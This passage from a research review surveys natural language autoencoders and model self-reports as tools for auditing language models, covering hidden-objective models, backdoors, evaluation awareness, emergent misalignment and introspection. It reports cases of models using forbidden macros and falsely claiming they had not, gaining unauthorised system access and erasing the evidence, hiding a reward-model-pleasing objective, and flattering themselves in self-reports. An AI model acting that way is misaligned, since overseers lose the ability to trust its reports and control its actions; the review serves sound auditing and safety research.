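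These results are consistent with each other, but the percentages are not probabilities that the model believes it is in a test. The rule of counting a transcript as aware based on one token out of 50 is arbitrary. It also missed some awareness that the model stated outright, since the measured rate on the blackmail test was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three manipulations in the same way. Some explanations counted as showing awareness support this objection. One for SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which shows that the model recognised a type of problem, but not that it thought anyone was evaluating it.

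A simpler check would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder's explanations because a model reviewing a whole transcript might connect clues it had not connected during the conversation, and a deceptive model might lie.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have the secret aim of pleasing reward models. Developers often use these programs during training to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. The researchers gave Haiku invented documents about a supposed Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting model has dozens of odd habits that all stem from its secret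 aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate this model. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew the biases were a documented phenomenon. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the incriminating documents but failed with one trained on other text. This time, the NLA and the sparse autoencoder were both trained only on generic text, and the agent could not search the model's training data.

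According to Anthropic, the agent found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts with the NLA and in under 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

This is direct evidence that an NLA can extract knowledge that a model conceals, because the researchers knew the right answer. But most attempts failed, and the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA helped the agent connect the odd habits to the motive, but did not help it find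 more of them. Access to the pretraining data also made the task much easier, since the agent could search for "reward model" and find the invented study almost immediately.

### True themes and false details

The explanations often contain confabulations, meaning fluent, specific claims with no support. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that even false claims were usually related to the subject. They also found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

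*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the explanations. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was discussing a real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

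The same explanations were still useful. A separate model that saw only the explanation correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of classification questions about the text's topic, tense and other properties. It picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. The count of unsupported claims may also somewhat overstate the method's errors, because an explanation can correctly describe what the model expected to come next without any support in the text so far.

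Longer training does not seem to reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues also point out that the reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right, so the description earns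 a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in confabulation.

Another remedy is to reward accurate claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge model check each explanation against the text and its likely continuations. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. Adding the check only for a short final phase made the claims much more accurate without making the explanations vague or hedged, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts introduced by steering.

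### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

Users of NLAs mostly want to know what the model is doing, which is harder to check than claims about a text, and Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score cannot establish it. They imagine an explanation with two claims: that a state becomes active at apologetic words such as "sorry", and that this state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The apologetic words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. Replacing the second claim, about what the state does, with a false one (for instance, that the model is estimating the reader's social class) would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction. Reconstruction therefore shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it describes the activation faithfully.

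An experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports this argument. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions and another a warm start on the standard kind. After full training, the two had almost the same FVE (0.68 and 0.70), but a judge model rated 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6 percent of the second's. Reinforcement learning had done little to correct the implausible start. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from a released NLA, similarly found that reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

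One reply is that the score does favour truth to some extent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld answer that all of these claims were about the text, so the result is no evidence that the score favours true claims about the model's reasoning. They add that deleting false claims close to the subject worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness and not truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

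Another reply is that researchers don't have to rely on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld think this approach works where it is least needed, because there may be no independent record to check against when someone suspects a released model of having a hidden goal or unspoken belief.

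Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test claims about what a state does. An auditor could edit that part of an explanation, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. If the edit does not affect the reconstruction, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. They also want identifying and explanatory claims reported separately, with the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the rest. The reward experiment shows that such steering tests are feasible, but also that they can confirm that a state affects a choice without showing whether the state is a belief.

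### Telling a true account from a close rival

Someone using explanations to supervise a model needs them to help separate true accounts of the model from false ones. Denamganaï tested whether the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B do this. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as of the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two details, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A judge model read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

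The judge's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account. Some rivals give themselves away, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with an explanation from a different conversation, which provides a floor, and then calculated

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 percent. For Gemma, it was about 25 percent. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100 percent. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. On that task, most of the methods that used either the explanations or the activation gained 58 to 74 percent on Qwen.

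This is less damaging than it may appear. A few snippets about a single activation will leave out most details of a conversation, but anyone who has the conversation can read them there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already advised against trusting details.

A second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Some hints changed the model's answer, while others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. Denamganaï told these cases apart by running the model again without the hint.

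The activations contained relevant information, since a linear probe could separate the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model and question set. But none of the explanations mentioned a hint, in more than a thousand cases across the two models. After Denamganaï removed the shortcut of assuming that a hint had worked whenever it pointed to a wrong answer, no method that read the explanations gained more than 8 percent. Replacing the explanations with the output of the logit lens or an activation oracle did not help, although the oracle received only a general request to describe the text, not a question about the hint.

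Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, used Qwen's explanations about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor does not explain these failures. Denamganaï attributes them to training that never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account. The study covers two fairly small models. Its hint experiment covered explanations at only one token position, so the hint might have appeared in explanations of other tokens.

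### What explanations add to the text

There is little reason to read activations if the resulting explanation contains only what a careful reader could find in the transcript. According to Denamganaï, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that existing tests of activation verbalisation tools can be passed using the transcript alone. It also found that the tools' outputs often reflect the describing model's knowledge instead of the target's. This is a particular risk for NLAs, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and shares its general knowledge.

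Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model holds but cannot report. They chose three attributes that help predict text but that chatbots probably never learn to name: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an English essay's writer. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute twice, once from the document and once from an NLA's explanations of Qwen3-8B's own activations at four to eight points in the document. The model did better with the explanations than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

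This is among the clearest evidence that NLAs can extract latent knowledge. The verbaliser sees only activations, so the clues must have been in them. But the verbaliser might have drawn some of the conclusions itself, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than an activation encodes. The advantage also depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B, so explanations of Qwen's activations would help it less. They may be most useful when the model under study detects things in a text that its supervisor misses, the situation that worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

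So far, reading activations has not helped predict what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that asked whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several activation-based tools, including NLAs, did no better than a reader with only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing's own test, which asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, improved early in training and then stopped improving, whatever changes they made to the NLA. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. But Denamganaï used probes to find this information for hints in the activations of both models, which weakens that explanation in the case of hints.

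More training can make an NLA worse at some tasks. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every skill they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing the secret words of Taboo models and at noticing concepts planted by steering. But they got worse at naming a book's period and at mentioning the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Explanations have limited space, so training may replace facts that an auditor would want with others that improve reconstruction more. FVE is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

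Part of the problem may be that a standard NLA reads only one layer. For some Taboo models, the secret word was easier to recover from an earlier layer than from the one the NLA was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads 28 layers, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. This version, combined with the brief accuracy check, improved most of their test results, but not those for hints or authors' ages.

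### Use in audits

Anthropic uses NLAs to examine models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never wrote this in its output.

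Bazzani and Mossing describe two further cases from Anthropic's reports on its models. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence, and the explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, explanations referred to a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In the macro and clean-up cases, the suspicious action is visible in the transcript and the explanation adds a motive. Šekrst and Geld say that reconstruction cannot confirm this kind of claim.

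Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so an auditor may not need a new NLA for every version. They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and gave the differences to the verbaliser, which named the secret word for most of the models. The method was better than a black-box comparison at detecting broader misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning, but worse than the best existing tools.

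The compute required limits how much of a model's work anyone can check this way. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the warm start. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried having the verbaliser describe the average of the activations over a stretch of text. This worked well for detecting that a model had made up a result after a tool failed, because signs of it appeared throughout the false passage. The method was poor at detecting the Taboo word, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and faded as the average took in more text.

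## Models asked to describe behaviour they were trained into

Asking a model what it has learned takes very little work compared with training a natural language autoencoder. To test whether the answers are accurate, researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour, but not on descriptions of it, and then ask the model what it does. Because they chose the behaviour, they can check the self-report against it.

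### An unnamed city

To describe a behaviour it has only seen examples of, a model has to find a pattern that no single example states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could do this with facts about the world. They gave places code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these places and known cities.

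One example gave the distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third leaves only one, Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no single example could reveal the answer.

After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five code-named places, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to reason first. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick the food people eat in City 50337 from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent. The researchers compared these scores with how often the models gave the same answer for the wrong code name, so a model that tended to answer "Paris" regardless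 of the code name would not have passed.

The models seem to have made the inference during training. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning essentially failed at the city task when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be recalling examples and working out the answer when asked. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often state a simple rule such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complex ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models.

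### Risk-takers that call themselves risk-takers

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe behaviour they were trained into. They fine-tuned some models always to choose the risky option, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and others always to choose the safe option. The training examples never labelled an option as risky. When asked about themselves with no examples in the prompt, the models trained to gamble tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, and those trained to play safe as cautious. Each group serves as a control for the other because they differed only in which options they had learned to choose.

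Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get the user to say a particular word without saying it first. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models. Some questions were direct, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Others asked how the model thought it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries, or how it felt when the user said "ring". The answers matched the trained behaviour in 100 percent of cases for risk, 82 percent for code, and 72 and 68 percent for two words in the game.

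These reports may not require much self-knowledge. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that an adapter trained on risky or safe choices added nearly the same vector to the activations of Gemma 3 12B whatever the text, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The logit lens mapped the vector from a model trained to play safe to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A vector like this pushes everything the model writes towards caution, including its choices and its descriptions of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector could also reproduce nearly all of the correct reports about code and the word game.

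On this account, the same cause produces both the behaviour and the report, and the model does not have to examine its own choices. This might not matter to an auditor, since the report is correct either way. However, the account gives little reason to expect good reports of behaviours that don't reduce to one general concept.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only after a trigger, and found that the models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent. By default, they could not output the trigger.

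Wang and colleagues could not reproduce even the partial success. Their Gemma models learned the triggered behaviour almost perfectly, but answered questions about having a backdoor less accurately than the original model did. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied versions of Qwen3-14B that had habits such as replying in French after a rare marker or adding a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. They say that a model asked a general question about itself tends to repeat what its assistant training taught it to say, for example that it is helpful and harmless. To address this, they train a separate adapter to produce the reports, which a later section covers.

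Triggers also make the question harder to answer well. A model that poisons only fish recipes behaves like an ordinary assistant in nearly every conversation, so "I give safe and helpful answers" is a fair description of most of its behaviour.

### Stating the weights behind a decision

"Risky" and "safe" are only two possible answers, so a model can often be right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test, in which models had to state numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with their own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

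w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value for one attribute, rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two flats differ only in these attributes. If the first flat has values of 0.9 and 0.5, it scores 72 − 20 = 52 on these two attributes. If the second has values of 0.4 and 0.1, it scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth takes the first. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character but not the weights.

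The researchers then estimated the weights each model was using from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the true weights were random, the models could not have reached these correlations using common sense about what people like in a flat. When the original models were asked the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

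Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further to report the correct weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The models also got better at reporting preferences that no one had trained into them. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could use the same common sense both to choose a cereal for Valjean and to say what mattered in the choice. The training might have taught it to express that common sense more accurately in numbers. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

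### A larger model, trained for longer

A model can learn a preference long before it can state that preference. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the weights they used and the intended ones. Only the largest began to report its weights with any accuracy. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with the models' choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

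With better training settings, the largest model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the first figure had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Someone who tested the model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it could not describe what it had learned.

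Where the model stores the preferences also seems to matter. The 14-billion-parameter model could not report accurately after ordinary training, but it did much better when Atkinson and colleagues confined training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. They suggest that preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. (They also tested whether choices and reports share an internal cause, a question for the next section.)

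The earlier work on cities had a similar result. When Wang and colleagues trained adapters on all of Gemma's layers, the model could answer hardly any questions about the unnamed city, but it had some ability to answer them when they trained an adapter on a single well-chosen layer. Whether a model can report something it has learned therefore depends partly on technical choices that the people questioning it may not know about.

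### A ban on garlic

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at talking about what it has learned. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version, the model learned from 900 of its own recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. In another, it earned a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. Neither kind of training mentioned a ban.

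Both versions of the model, one trained on recipes and the other with rewards, learned to avoid the five banned ingredients. When asked what they would put in each of 100 new dishes, they left out all five about 90 percent of the time, up from 4 percent before training. But when Agarwal asked them to list the ingredients they would use, and then the ones a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, they named fewer of the banned ingredients than before training. The average fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 after training on recipes and to 0.07 after training with rewards.

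The original model's 0.48 is a weak basis for comparison, because that model had no ban to report and must have named a banned ingredient for some other reason. When another question told it, falsely, that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones, it named at least one of the five in 65 percent of its answers. The trained models' low scores do show that they failed to report the ban, and a further result suggests why. Asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional version of the dish, the original model mentioned a banned ingredient 93 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after training on recipes and 14 percent after training with rewards.

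The models had apparently learned to avoid the words regardless of who was supposed to be cooking. A model that avoids the word "garlic" can't easily say that it avoids garlic, much as the Taboo model had trouble writing its secret word even when it didn't refuse to reveal it. Adding 20 training examples that named all five banned ingredients did not raise the score above 0.16.

Self-report did well on another measure. Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use in a dish and checked the answer against the recipe it wrote. The answers were 87.8 percent accurate in predicting whether each ingredient appeared, compared with 83.8 percent for the best probe and 77.4 percent for always guessing what was usual for each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model can access the constraint but cannot list it on request.

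However, the figures behind this comparison can't describe the same behaviour. The model in this test left garlic out of only 19 percent of its recipes, which looks more like a model that never learned the ban, whereas both trained versions left all five ingredients out of more than 90 percent of theirs. Even without this problem, listing the ingredients for a dish is very similar to writing the recipe, so a model could do it well without knowing that it follows any rule.

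### Harmful models' opinions of themselves

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can detect this change in themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and then on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

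Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But after the second round of training, the models' self-ratings improved more than their behaviour. The trivia models' self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining harm was mostly in the two smaller models.

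Whether a model's self-description matches its behaviour also depends on the subject of the harmful training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and had each resulting model choose whether it resembled an AI system aligned with human values or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice never did. Yet the legal and security models answered more than 90 percent of the test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

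The models that denied being misaligned also denied that their harmful answers were typical of them. When shown one of its own answers next to an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as more typical 97 percent of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time if it was harmful. However, when asked to rate themselves on a scale, these models rated themselves as slightly more misaligned than the original model did.

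Weckauff and colleagues point out that even a model's correct reports about its behaviour may not come from self-knowledge. A model that has learned to play a malicious assistant will also sound malicious when it talks about itself.

### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

In all these experiments, researchers had deliberately trained a behaviour into the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models can describe tendencies they already have. They gave 12 models from six developers nine tests of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating to earn a reward. Each test covers many situations. In the sycophancy test, for example, each situation is an exam subject, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each situation,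 and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

A model that knows itself should predict its own behaviour better than it predicts the behaviour of AI systems in general, and better than other models predict its behaviour. The table gives average correlations for three kinds of prediction.

| What the models were given | Prediction about itself | Prediction about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models' predictions about themselves |
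|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking it about itself. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did, although averaging also removes some noise. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

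Similar behaviour across models does not fully explain this. On some tests models do behave alike, which leaves little for a model to know about itself in particular. But on a test of whether AI agents follow company policies, nearly all of the reliably measured variation was specific to the model. Models were also worse at using a record of their own past behaviour (0.19) than a different model given the same record (0.28).

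The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at describing themselves when working from a description, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

The one modest exception came when models saw the exact questions. Their predictions then contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models did not (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly in the tests of discrimination and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar warn that this might reflect a good reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

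### Predicting one answer and describing a habit

A model can be good at predicting its next answer and still know little about how it usually behaves. To predict a single answer, the model may only need to work out what it would say and report some feature of that answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training, although limiting its answer to the 50 possible words made this easier.

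Blandfort and Pawar found that training can improve a model's predictions of its answers to single prompts without improving its descriptions of its general behaviour. They trained four models on 30,000 examples of predicting features of their own answers. On new kinds of question, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 34 to 70 percent. But the correlation between Llama's descriptions of its general behaviour and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models directly on their measured rates of behaviour improved some descriptions, but the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, and the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to describe.

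One tentative explanation is that when a model answers a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of situations is a fact about its weights, and may not be represented in its activations at any one moment. This resembles Chalmers's distinction between active and standing attitudes.

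### Why some reports succeed

Models trained to take risks could say so, which should not have been possible if habits were never represented in activations. The constant vector that Wang and colleagues found may explain this exception. The models' training put the concept of risk into the activations for every prompt, including questions about the model itself. Macbeth's preferences could be available for a similar reason, since the prompt names Macbeth and the kind of decision, and the model may have stored the preferences under those cues. A question about how often a model gives in to users contains no such cue. This account fits the results, but no one has tested it directly.

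Model size probably explains some of the disagreement. Agarwal's model had 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion could not report their decision weights after ordinary training either. A larger model might have named the banned ingredients. But size does not seem to help models report general habits, at least in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, so it may matter mainly when training has given the model something specific to report.

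The wording of the question also matters. Bozoukov and colleagues' model said it wrote insecure code when asked directly whether it did, while Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model called itself aligned when asked to choose between two descriptions of an AI. These were different models, but the second question also invites the favourable self-description that assistants learn in training. Questions about Macbeth's taste in flats avoid this problem because no answer makes the assistant look bad. Similarly, the censored models described earlier judged false statements more accurately when they took them to be another model's.

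The successful experiments were also designed so that generic answers would fail. Random weights can't be guessed from general knowledge, and a standard description of an AI assistant can't be right about both a model trained to gamble and one trained to play safe. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned lacks this safeguard, but can ask other models the same question, or ask about AI agents in general, and count only the difference as information about the model being audited. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, that difference was very small.

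## Planted concepts: testing whether a self-report comes from the inner state

A model can describe itself correctly from general knowledge of AI systems, without using any information about its inner state. It may also infer that state from its own output. For example, a model steered towards one subject can write a few sentences about it, then use those sentences to infer that it is fixated on the subject.

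Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most likely word. This report is accurate but fails the fourth condition, because the model did not recognise the concept before writing it.

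Researchers test for introspection in two main ways. They compare a model's reports about itself with a well-informed outsider's reports about it, or they plant a known state in the model and check whether its reports reflect that state.

### A model against an outsider

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training two models on the same facts about one of them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. Each question quoted a prompt and asked for a property of the answer Llama would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Llama had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of questions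 about Llama. If Llama's predictions relied only on patterns in the training examples, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

On tasks that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4 percent against 36.6 percent, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not help GPT-4o much, and its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

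After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

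The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. When asked about a feature of a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

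Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would explain both the successes and the failures. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may work out in its earlier layers that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u" in later ones. This process would not work for a whole story. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would be privileged access, but object that it needs no second-order computation, meaning a process that represents the model's own states as such. Such access also has little practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can run the model on it.

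Other comparisons have found no advantage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a similar result for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their answers would change if a prompt were different. Both improved substantially, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well as the other model did.

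Some tests that seem to require privileged access can be passed using the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed them, and it matched or beat the model. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

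### Explaining its own activations and another model's

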